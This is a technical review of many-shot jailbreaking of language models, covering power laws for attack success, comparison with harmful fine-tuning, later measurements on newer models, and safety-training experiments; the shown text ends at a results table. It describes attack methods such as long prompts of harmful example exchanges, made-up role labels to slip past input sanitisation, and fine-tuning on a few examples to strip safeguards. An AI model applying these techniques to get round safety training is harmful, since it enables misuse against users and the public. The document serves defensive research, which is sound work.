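# Many-shot jailbreaking power laws and their relation to fine-tuning

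## Two ways to make a trained model misbehave, and what might link them

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a large language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker writes a long prompt with dozens to hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant does the forbidden thing, and puts the real request at the end. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, can produce the same misbehaviour from the same kind of material. Fine-tuning changes the model until someone retrains it, whereas a prompt leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the conversation. If the two are nevertheless the same process at different strengths, developers can learn something about fine-tuning by measuring prompting, and a defence against one ought to help against the other. If they are different processes, a model that resists long prompts may have no protection against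 fine-tuning.

### Safety training, prompts and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on the text in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text, after which it will continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant and refuse harmful requests. The part of this later training that concerns harm is called safety training.

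Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers in sample conversations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Training can use a lot of data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models (6.9 billion weights) on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, 26,000 of them about safety.

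A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still learn a task from examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. Each example exchange in a prompt is called a shot.

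Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without safety training write hundreds of question-and-answer pairs, or shots. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue and added the target question. On the tasks they tried against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five shots never worked and 256 worked consistently. Shorter versions of the attack already existed, but the long version needed larger context windows. These grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same research. Researchers are still working on defences, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) covers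 later models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, or a developer who offers it as a service. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a minimisation. Each training example i has a system prompt s_i (standing instructions to the model), a user message u_i and a wanted answer a_i. With θ for the current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

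Σ −log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ)

At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates which changes to the weights would make the wanted answers more likely, and moves the weights a little in that direction. It can go through the same examples several times. The procedure is the same whether the wanted answers are harmful or harmless.

### Attack success rate and negative log-likelihood

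The obvious measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of test requests that get behaviour the model would normally refuse. Researchers compute it by sampling answers from the model and judging each one. Anil and colleagues judged answers with an automatic classifier, which matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers.

Their main curves use a different measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The researcher picks a response in advance and takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0 for a response with probability 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 13.8 for one in a million. A lower NLL means a more likely response, so a successful attack lowers the NLL of the harmful answer.

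Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they show changes in an attack's effectiveness long before the attack has any visible success. Suppose that a longer prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who samples 100 answers to each prompt will almost certainly see no harmful ones and record a success rate of 0% both times, while the NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2.

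NLL is computed for one particular response, but a model may give the same harmful help in quite different words. NLL also grows with length because a response's NLL is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, so a 200-token answer in which every token has probability one half has an NLL of about 139. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore divide by the number of tokens, and they describe NLL as a proxy for the probability that the model departs from its safety training. The proxy is closest on yes-or-no questions, where the response is a single word and its probability is very nearly the success rate. For longer answers, the NLL at which an attack begins to work varies by dataset, so each needs its own threshold.

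NLL also gives the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning a common scale. For a many-shot prompt with n question-and-answer pairs and a target question q*, Anil and colleagues average the quantity

−log P(a* | q_1, a_1, …, q_n, a_n, q*)

over many draws of the pairs and the target. This is the same kind of quantity that Qi and colleagues minimise in fine-tuning. A prompt lowers it by changing the text that comes before the answer, and fine-tuning lowers it by changing θ. A shared scale does not mean a shared mechanism, but it does allow a researcher to draw both curves on one graph.

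### The power law and the number of shots an attack needs

As the number of shots rises, the NLL of the harmful response follows a power law on the tasks that Anil and colleagues examined:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve, usually called the intercept, and a higher intercept means a more resistant model. The exponent α, also called the slope, sets how quickly more shots lower the NLL. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. When K is 0, log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. When K is positive, the line flattens out as n grows.

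Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the attack is to succeed with no shots. That is a fair guide to its meaning, but the formula has no finite value at n = 0. Strictly, C + K is the height of the fitted curve at one shot.

The formula makes it possible to calculate how long a prompt an attacker needs. Let L* be the NLL at which the attack counts as successful. Setting the curve equal to L* and rearranging gives

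C n^(−α) = L* − K

n^α = C / (L* − K)

n* = (C / (L* − K))^(1/α)

If L* is less than or equal to K, no number of shots is enough, because the curve approaches K without reaching it.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not come from a real model. The threshold L* is 0.5 throughout, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for a one-word answer. In the starting case, the same answer has a probability of about 2% after one shot.

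| Case | C | α | K | Shots needed (n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| C doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| α halved | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| K raised to 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 256 |
| K raised to 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no number is enough |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α squares the number needed, so it has a far larger effect on attacks that were already long. If an attack needed 64 shots at α = 0.5, doubling C would raise that to 256, and halving α would raise it to 4,096. At about 125 tokens per shot, these attacks take up 8,000, 32,000 and 512,000 tokens, and only a very large context window can hold the last.

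The effect of safety training therefore depends on which parameter it changes. If it raises only C, the attacker needs more shots, and the next increase in context length may make room for them. If it brings α close to 0, extra shots stop helping the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that training mostly raised the intercept, but Ackerman and Panickssery, working with a smaller model and a different training set, report that it flattened the slope. On one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery put the threshold at a per-token NLL of about 1.0 and project that their retrained model would reach it at roughly 256 shots, about four times what its context window can hold.

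### The puzzle, and the budget account

Attackers can undo safety training by putting many shots in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which often takes very few examples. Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. More recently, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that 13 examples were enough for every model it tested except Gemma 2, and *TamperBench* (2026) found at least one highly effective tampering attack for each of 21 models, whatever their size or added defences.

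This is puzzling because resistance to prompts seems to offer so little protection against attacks on a model's internals. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, though it concerns suppressed knowledge and not refusals. They trained a model to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, and its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 70% to 26%. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack that altered the model's weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective and could undo the unlearning methods they tested within 16 steps.

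One proposed reason for such low numbers is that safety training is shallow. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer the most, so a small adjustment at the start can undo the rest. The paper also uses shallowness to explain why certain prompt attacks work, such as adding a string of text that leads the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. Shallowness alone would therefore make a model vulnerable to both fine-tuning and prompt attacks, so it does not explain why a model would resist one but not the other.

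According to the budget account, fine-tuning defeats safety training more easily than prompting only because it applies more optimisation. Each harmful example moves the model towards the behaviour, whether it appears in the prompt or in the training data. When the examples are in a prompt, the model processes each one once and adapts without changing its weights. In fine-tuning, the training program directly calculates how to make the harmful answer more likely, and can repeat the calculation many times on the same example. If this hypothesis is right, the model in the biology case had no special resistance to prompts, and the prompts applied too little optimisation to change its behaviour. Part of the hypothesis's appeal is that, as Anil and colleagues point out, the power laws of in-context learning resemble those that other researchers had found for pretraining and fine-tuning.

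In its strictest form the budget account is quite precise. Suppose that one fine-tuning example is always worth c shots. After m fine-tuning examples the NLL should then be

NLL = C (c m)^(−α) + K

The strict form of the hypothesis predicts that the fine-tuning curve has the same exponent and floor as the prompting curve, and that only its height above the floor differs, by a factor of c^(−α). A looser form lets the value of an example vary during training and predicts only that the two curves have similar shapes.

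The hypothesis also implies that equal budgets have equal effects. However, c is not fixed in advance, so a researcher can always choose a value that makes the two curves meet at some point. A fairer test is to match the two routes on one behaviour, for instance by finding the number of shots and the number of training examples that give the same NLL, and then compare them on requests not used for the matching. If only budget matters, the results should agree on those requests too.

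Finally, if the budget account is right, safety training should increase the number of shots and the number of fine-tuning examples needed to make a model misbehave by the same factor. If 64 shots have the same effect as 8 fine-tuning examples, then c is 8, and a change in safety training that raises the number of shots needed to 256 should raise the number of fine-tuning examples needed to 32. This holds whether the change affects C, α or K, since each of them appears in both formulas. A form of safety training that greatly increased the number of shots needed but left the number of fine-tuning examples unchanged would be evidence against the budget account.

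The rival view is that the two routes change different things. One way to make this exact comes from Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, which treat the model as weighing hypotheses about what kind of text it is producing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the odds that the model is following a given behaviour as

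log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the prior is the weight the model gives to the behaviour before it sees any examples, and the likelihood ratio is the evidence that the examples supply. Shots add evidence but don't change the prior. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, does change the prior. Bigelow and colleagues don't extend this distinction to fine-tuning, but it could support the rival view, because fine-tuning may alter the prior, or even the way the model weighs evidence, while a prompt can only add evidence. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model could then behave identically on one test and differently on the next. Safety training could also make a model need more evidence without making its weights harder to change, in which case a gap between prompting and fine-tuning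 would not be surprising.

The measurements of Che and colleagues give some support to both sides. Across their models, those vulnerable to one kind of attack tend to be vulnerable to others, and three underlying dimensions account for 89% of the variation. This is roughly the pattern that a shared resistance to optimisation would produce. But the largest of those dimensions appears to separate the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the rest. None of the five prompt attacks was a many-shot jailbreak, so the results are only indirect evidence about the budget account.

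## How attack success grows with the number of examples in the prompt

Most of what researchers know about how many-shot jailbreaking scales comes from experiments by Anil and colleagues. They attacked five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. They ran most of the detailed tests on Claude 2.0. They did not include Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide the log-probabilities needed to calculate negative log-likelihood (NLL).

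### The original experiments

The team tested three kinds of misbehaviour. For malicious use, they had a model without safety training write about 10,000 questions that an assistant should refuse, in four categories, and checked 200 from each category by hand. For malevolent personality, they used existing yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. For insults, they paired 568 harmless, human-written questions with abusive answers.

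To measure success rates, Anil and colleagues took a long series of question-and-answer pairs and cut it from the front to make shorter prompts. The 8-shot prompt is therefore the end of the 16-shot prompt, and both lead up to the same target question. A fair comparison requires the same target questions at every length, because if the questions at 64 shots happened to be easier, the higher success rate could be mistaken for an effect of the extra shots.

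The researchers measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of every answer in a long series of examples with a single pass through the model. This works because a language model bases each token's probability only on the text before it, so the first answer is scored with no examples before it, the second with one, and so on. They repeated this with many overlapping series from the same shuffled list and averaged the NLL at each position. Because the series overlap, the averages for different numbers of shots cover mostly the same answers. This reduces noise but adds some bias, which disappears as the dataset grows.

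The table gives the success rates for Claude 2.0 on the malicious questions, in per cent.

| Shots | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 8.20 | 11.72 | 3.91 |
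| 64 | 36.72 | 33.20 | 31.25 | 13.67 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 64.45 | 39.84 | 28.91 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 67.58 | 57.42 | 39.06 |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.39% probably means one harmful answer out of 256. With so few successes, the rates at one, two and four shots are indistinguishable. The success rates climb quickly above 16 shots. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, although going from 128 to 205 shots added only three percentage points in the discrimination category. Even at 205 shots, the attack failed on 27% of the deception questions and 61% of the violent or hateful ones.

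Other tasks needed fewer shots. Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time by about 128 shots.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. In HarmBench's results for that model, the best earlier black-box attack (one that needs no access to the weights) reached 2%. That attack was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Different automatic judges produced the two figures, but the judge behind the 31% was usually stricter when they disagreed, so the difference in judges is unlikely to explain the gap. When the team phrased the requests in the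 shots in the style of other known attacks, the success rate rose to around 40%.

### Why a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump

Doubling the shots from 8 to 16 multiplies the attack success rate for deception on Claude 2.0 by five, and the next three doublings multiply it by 3.1, 2.0 and 1.4. If the rate followed a power law, each doubling would multiply it by the same factor. The power law that Anil and colleagues report holds for the NLL.

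On a yes-or-no question the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−NLL). When K is 0, the power law therefore implies a success rate of

P = exp(−C n^(−α))

The next table works this out for invented values, C = 20 and α = 1.

| Shots | NLL | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 32 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 64 | 0.31 | 73% |
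| 128 | 0.16 | 86% |

The NLL halves each time the number of shots doubles, but the success rate stays below 1% up to 4 shots and then climbs from 8% at 8 shots to 73% at 64. If x = C n^(−α), the change in P per unit of ln n is α x e^(−x). This is largest at x = 1, where the NLL is 1 and the success rate is 37%. An attack can therefore seem to start working suddenly at a certain length, even though the NLL has been falling along the same power law since the first shot.

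The conversion is only approximate for a whole set of questions, because the NLL is an average of logarithms. Suppose a model is certain to answer one question harmfully and has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on another. The average NLL is 6.9, which would mean a success rate of 0.1% on a single question, but the real rate over the two questions is 50%. A few questions on which the attack rarely works can keep the average NLL high even if it works on most of the others.

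A separate power law applies to attacks that repeat the attempt without adding examples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes findings that minus the logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no fixed exponent in more recent experiments, and traced one reported departure from the power law to the hardest prompts in a finite test set. Neither result tests the effect of adding examples, since both measure a different quantity under a different method of attack. But they do show how much the mix of easy and hard questions can affect the shape of an averaged curve.

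### Harmless tasks, changed formats and changed topics

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking was ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples. To check, they tested Claude 2.0's base model on six harmless question-answering datasets, covering areas such as logic, trivia and common sense, and measured the NLL of the correct answers. The NLL again fell roughly as a power of the number of examples.

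This supports their view and matters for the budget account. On its own it is fairly weak evidence, because different processes can produce power laws and a formula with three adjustable parameters fits many falling curves. Similar curves also appear well outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the errors of video models and reports one case in which error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the examples, an exponent of about 0.09. It also tests statistically whether each slope differs from zero, while Anil and colleagues give no error bars for their curves.

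Changing the format of the prompt shifted the intercept but left the slope about the same. In the insults setting, the team swapped the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered them. So blocking the standard labels may only change the number of shots an attacker needs.

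The researchers replaced the usual user and assistant labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. They then compared the model's internal activations at those words with the direction that normally separates the assistant from the user. Over the first few exchanges, the activations came to align with the roles the new labels stood for, which suggests that the model can learn from the prompt alone which label belongs to which speaker.

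The topic of the examples made more difference. When the target questions were about deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In most of the other categories, leaving out the target's topic weakened the attack, but success still rose steadily with the number of shots. An attacker can therefore get help with a subject they have no examples of, provided their examples are varied enough. The failure of the discrimination examples shows that a large number of harmful answers is not sufficient if they are all of one kind.

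### How far the slope depends on the floor

For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can almost treat the exponent α as a property of the model and read it off a graph, because the floor K can be close to zero. In the psychopathy tests, the NLLs fall well below 0.1.

Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, so long answers have large totals, 100 nats or more for the insults and about 400 to 560 for the malicious questions. (A nat is the unit of NLL when the logarithm is natural.) Even a fully compliant model gives any particular wording of a long answer a tiny probability. The part of the NLL that comes from the choice of wording remains however many shots the attacker adds, so K has to include it.

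The slope then depends heavily on the value of K. Suppose that the NLL falls from 120 nats at 2 shots to 100 nats at 32. For any chosen K,

α = ln((120 − K) / (100 − K)) / ln(32 / 2)

With K = 0 this is ln 1.2 / ln 16, or about 0.07. With K = 90 it is ln 3 / ln 16, or about 0.40. The following figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Anil and colleagues. All four curves pass through the same two points.

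| K | α | NLL at 8 shots | NLL at 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 109.5 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 109.2 | 85.7 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 108.3 | 90.0 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 107.3 | 93.3 |

The curves differ by only about 2 nats in 108 at 8 shots, which noise could easily hide, but by 10 nats at 512 shots. Data from short prompts may therefore not be enough to distinguish a curve that falls slowly to a low floor from one that falls quickly to a high floor, although the two give quite different forecasts.

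An uncertain floor can also make a change in the intercept look like a change in the slope. If C doubles on the curve with K = 90 and α stays the same, the NLL falls from 150 to 110 nats over the same range. A researcher who assumes that K is 0 would find that the slope had risen from 0.07 to 0.11, when only the intercept had changed. Claims that a treatment changed only the intercept or only the slope are safest when the answers are short or when the researcher has estimated K for each curve. The same caution applies to the budget account's prediction that prompting and fine-tuning have equal exponents.

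A further problem is that the NLL of a long answer mixes willingness with wording. The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability that the model complies at all, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses those exact words:

−log P(answer) = −log P(complies) − log P(answer | complies)

If a prompt raises the chance of compliance from one in a million to certainty, the first term falls by 13.8 nats. In the example above, the NLL fell by 20, so at least 6 nats must have come from the model getting better at predicting the wording. This is quite likely in practice, because the same model wrote both the shots and the target answers in these datasets, so the shots show the model under attack the style of the target answers as well as examples of compliance with harmful requests.

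Ackerman and Panickssery provide a real case in which behaviour changed much more than NLL. They repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 shots and also found a power law, in their case for per-token NLL. On the insults data, their reported slope for the model as Meta released it implies that NLL fell by at most about 10% between 4 and 48 shots (the present author's calculation). Over the same range, the share of answers that one of their two automatic judges rated inappropriate rose from 42% to 96%. The average NLL over all tokens may change little even when NLL changes a lot on the few tokens that determine whether the model complies.

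None of this undermines the power law on yes-or-no questions, where there is hardly any wording to learn. But it does mean the exponents for long answers are not yet good measures of how fast a model's resistance weakens as examples are added.

### The bounded power law

The plain formula also has trouble at the other end of the curve, since it gives no finite NLL for a prompt with no examples. Anil and colleagues describe the curves of their five models as straight only once there are enough shots. In an appendix they offer an alternative, the bounded power law:

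NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new parameter n_c sets the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend downwards. With no shots, the NLL is finite and equals C + K. When n is much larger than n_c, the 1 is negligible and the curve behaves like the ordinary power law. The slope of NLL − K on logarithmic axes is −α n/(n + n_c), so if n_c is 16 and α is 1, the apparent exponent is 0.2 at 4 shots, 0.5 at 16 and 0.8 at 64.

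Results from short prompts can therefore understate how quickly the attack improves as more examples are added. A positive K bends the curve the other way, flattening it at large n. Over a limited range, the two bends could partly cancel and make the curve look almost straight.

The bounded form fitted the psychopathy results well, even at small n, for models of several sizes from a family older than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that its extra parameter alone may explain the good fit, and they leave the exact form of the curve open. For forecasting, the choice of form matters most when extrapolating from only a few shots.

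### Later measurements, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.4

Success rates on later models usually rise with the number of shots, but not always. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested attacks with 32 to 256 shots. The success rate for Qwen 2.5 7B rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. The rate for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 10% in a 32-shot test. The shot counts for Qwen and Llama are uncertain because the paper's main table lists the same 39.5% and 63.5% as 32-shot results.

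Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found a clearer reversal. They asked models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families 50 harmful questions, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When the prompt opened with an instruction meant to encourage misbehaviour, attack success first peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window. With a harmless opening instruction, attack success mostly stayed low until that final rise.

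Kim and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the number of shots from that of prompt length, since the two normally grow together. They filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long shots, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, and found that success depended mainly on the prompt's length. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text. Unlike in the original study, varied topics gave no consistent advantage. They suggest that this difference may come from their use of public datasets, whereas the earlier team had a model write new examples.

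These results are hard to explain if the model is only learning from harmful examples. Prompt length cannot fully explain them either, because on Claude 2.0 a prompt full of discrimination examples failed while the same number of varied examples succeeded. Two processes may well be involved, learning from the examples and a general weakening of safety behaviour in very long prompts. A test on Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training also suggests this. Harmful examples made that model more likely to misbehave, but harmless ones had little effect, so instruction training seems to have introduced the vulnerability to harmless filler. Learning from examples is the obvious counterpart to fine-tuning on harmful data, so an experiment that compares prompting with fine-tuning needs a harmless control prompt of the same length.

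Even a few examples appear to matter on newer models. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with up to 12 examples. The text-only attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 10.8% of the time with no examples, 29.2% with 4, 35.7% with 8 and 46.9% with 12. Their theory predicts an S-shaped curve, but the first four examples added the most, which does not fit a plain S-curve starting from 10.8%. Variety also made the attack more successful. With eight examples, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 26.2% when all of them came from one category of harm and 41.9% when they came from eight. This agrees with the original study but not with Kim and colleagues. However, the attacks also included small adversarial changes to the text or images, so they were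 stronger than plain many-shot prompts.

The 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and the 10% for GPT-4o don't show that the newer model is weaker, because the attacks differed and success rates depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same type of attack, requests in less common languages, and got a success rate of 96.0% with a keyword search but 2.7% with a language model following a stricter scoring guide. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking ranged from 12.5% to 50% across four models. The lowest rate was on a Mistral model, although the attack had almost always worked on an older Mistral model with the psychopathy questions. Trends within one study that uses the same judge and questions throughout are much more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

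For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the number of examples an attack needs also depends on how long the model reasons. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran many-shot attacks on o1-mini and o1-preview. The models had to solve arithmetic and other math problems while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but success fell as the models used more computation for reasoning. In some cases success rose at first, perhaps because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's pattern at all. The evidence on reasoning was mixed for requests to help with real misuse, where the rules are less clear than in arithmetic.

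Later studies have found that more examples tend to produce more misbehaviour across several generations of models, but the power law has been tested far less. Of these studies, only Ackerman and Panickssery measured the NLL, on one small model with no more than 48 shots, and Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper. The others counted successes, which can reveal a plateau or a reversal but cannot show whether the NLL still follows a power law. The NLL is harder to measure for reasoning models because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a researcher would have to average over many possible chains of reasoning to get each point on the curve.

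## What happens to the curve after safety training

If safety training raises only the intercept, a longer prompt can still overcome the training, so Anil and colleagues hoped to lower the exponent. They did not succeed, but Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve of a smaller model by training it on longer attacks.

### More of the usual training

Anil and colleagues first asked whether developers could counter the attack with more of their usual training. They measured the shot curve at several stages of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which encourage helpful, honest and harmless answers but do not target many-shot attacks. On the insults data, they took measurements from 10% of the way through supervised fine-tuning to its end, and from 20% to 80% of the way through reinforcement learning. They also measured the curve on the deception questions during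 reinforcement learning.

The NLL of the harmful answers rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. (The caption to their graph describes the intercept as decreasing. The main text makes clear that the NLL went up and the probability of harm went down.)

A higher intercept can still greatly increase the number of shots an attack needs. When K is 0, a 10% rise in C multiplies that number by 1.2 if α is 0.5 and by almost 4 if α is 0.07. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But a technique that lowers C by about 10% would cancel the gain from training. When they combined the shots with another known jailbreak, which makes each reply open by agreeing to help, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length.

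The team also checked whether reinforcement learning had merely made the model overconfident. A model that puts more probability on its most likely answers must put less on the rest, which raises the NLL of a harmful answer even if the model is no safer. To test for this, they recalculated the insults curve for Claude 2.0 at softmax temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the curve by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

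This simple kind of overconfidence therefore explains little of the higher intercept. But a change in the model's style could also make a fixed answer less likely, and using one temperature for every token cannot correct for that.

### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues next put many-shot attacks into the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts in which the example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmful or harmless. The model learned to produce a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. The training prompts had 1 to 10 shots and the test prompts had 1 to 30.

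After up to 1.07 billion tokens of this training, the intercept had risen and the exponent was largely unchanged. This held for harmful answers to both harmful and harmless questions. The model was therefore less likely to misbehave on a short prompt, but it still learned harmful behaviour from the examples.

For reinforcement learning, the team started from a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet been trained this way. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. When the model gave a harmful answer, a preference model (a model that scores answers roughly as human raters would) gave it a low score, and training made such answers less likely. After 200 steps the outcome was the same, with a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent. Varying the share of attacks in the training prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

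Anil and colleagues conclude that none of this training gives lasting protection. They think an effective method would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor K, and they saw no significant change in K either.

A change in the floor is harder to rule out than a change in the exponent, because over a short range a raised floor looks very much like a raised intercept. Suppose the NLL of a long answer falls from 120 nats at 2 shots to 100 at 32, and K is 0. If training raises C by 20%, the new curve runs from 144 to 120. If training instead adds 22 nats at every length, raising K to 22, the new curve runs from 142 to 122. The two curves differ by 2 nats at each end, and by only about 5 at 512 shots. With enough context, an attacker could push the first curve as low as they liked, but could never get the second below 22. The longest test of the supervised training had only 30 shots.

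### Harmless answers and the problem of wording

The same experiments did flatten the curves for harmless answers. Before the targeted training, examples of harmless answers in the prompt made further harmless answers more likely. By the end, they had almost no effect, and the exponent had gone to zero. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what these answers look like, so the examples gave it no new information.

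The harmful curves may also have stayed steep partly because the model was trained on many harmless answers but never trained to produce a harmful one. It could therefore still learn the wording of harmful answers from examples in the prompt.

The harmless answers raise a similar doubt about the intercept. Their NLL rose during reinforcement learning, even though the training was meant to encourage harmless behaviour. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting away from the wording of the test answers, because it was learning from general examples of helpful behaviour as well as from the attacks. If drift can raise the NLL of a harmless answer, it can also raise the NLL of a harmful one, in which case some of the apparent gain in safety would just be drift.

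Neither point shows that the main finding is wrong. Ordinary safety training clearly did not protect Claude 2.0 from long attacks. But the claim that targeted training does not change the exponent is based on the negative log-likelihood of long answers, and yes-or-no questions would give a cleaner test.

### A flatter curve on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned all its weights in one pass over about 4,000 examples. The attacks had 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful questions, and each ended with a refusal or a polite answer. They computed the training loss only on that last reply, so the model was not learning to reproduce the harmful answers before it. The data also included normal conversations and a number-sequence task that the model could solve only by learning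 from examples in the prompt.

Half of the attacks used the model's standard labels for the user and the assistant. The other half put an entire false dialogue with made-up labels inside one user message. A company that runs its own model can remove the standard labels from user input, a step called input sanitisation, and attackers use made-up labels to get around it.

The researchers tested prompts of 0 to 48 shots, with 100 target questions per dataset. The insults and one set of harmful questions came from the same sources as the training data but were different examples. Two more sets of harmful questions came from other sources. The table gives the results for attacks with made-up labels. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the per-token NLL for each doubling of the number of shots, so a negative slope means more shots help the attacker. The intercept is on the same logarithmic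 scale.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 ± 0.002 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

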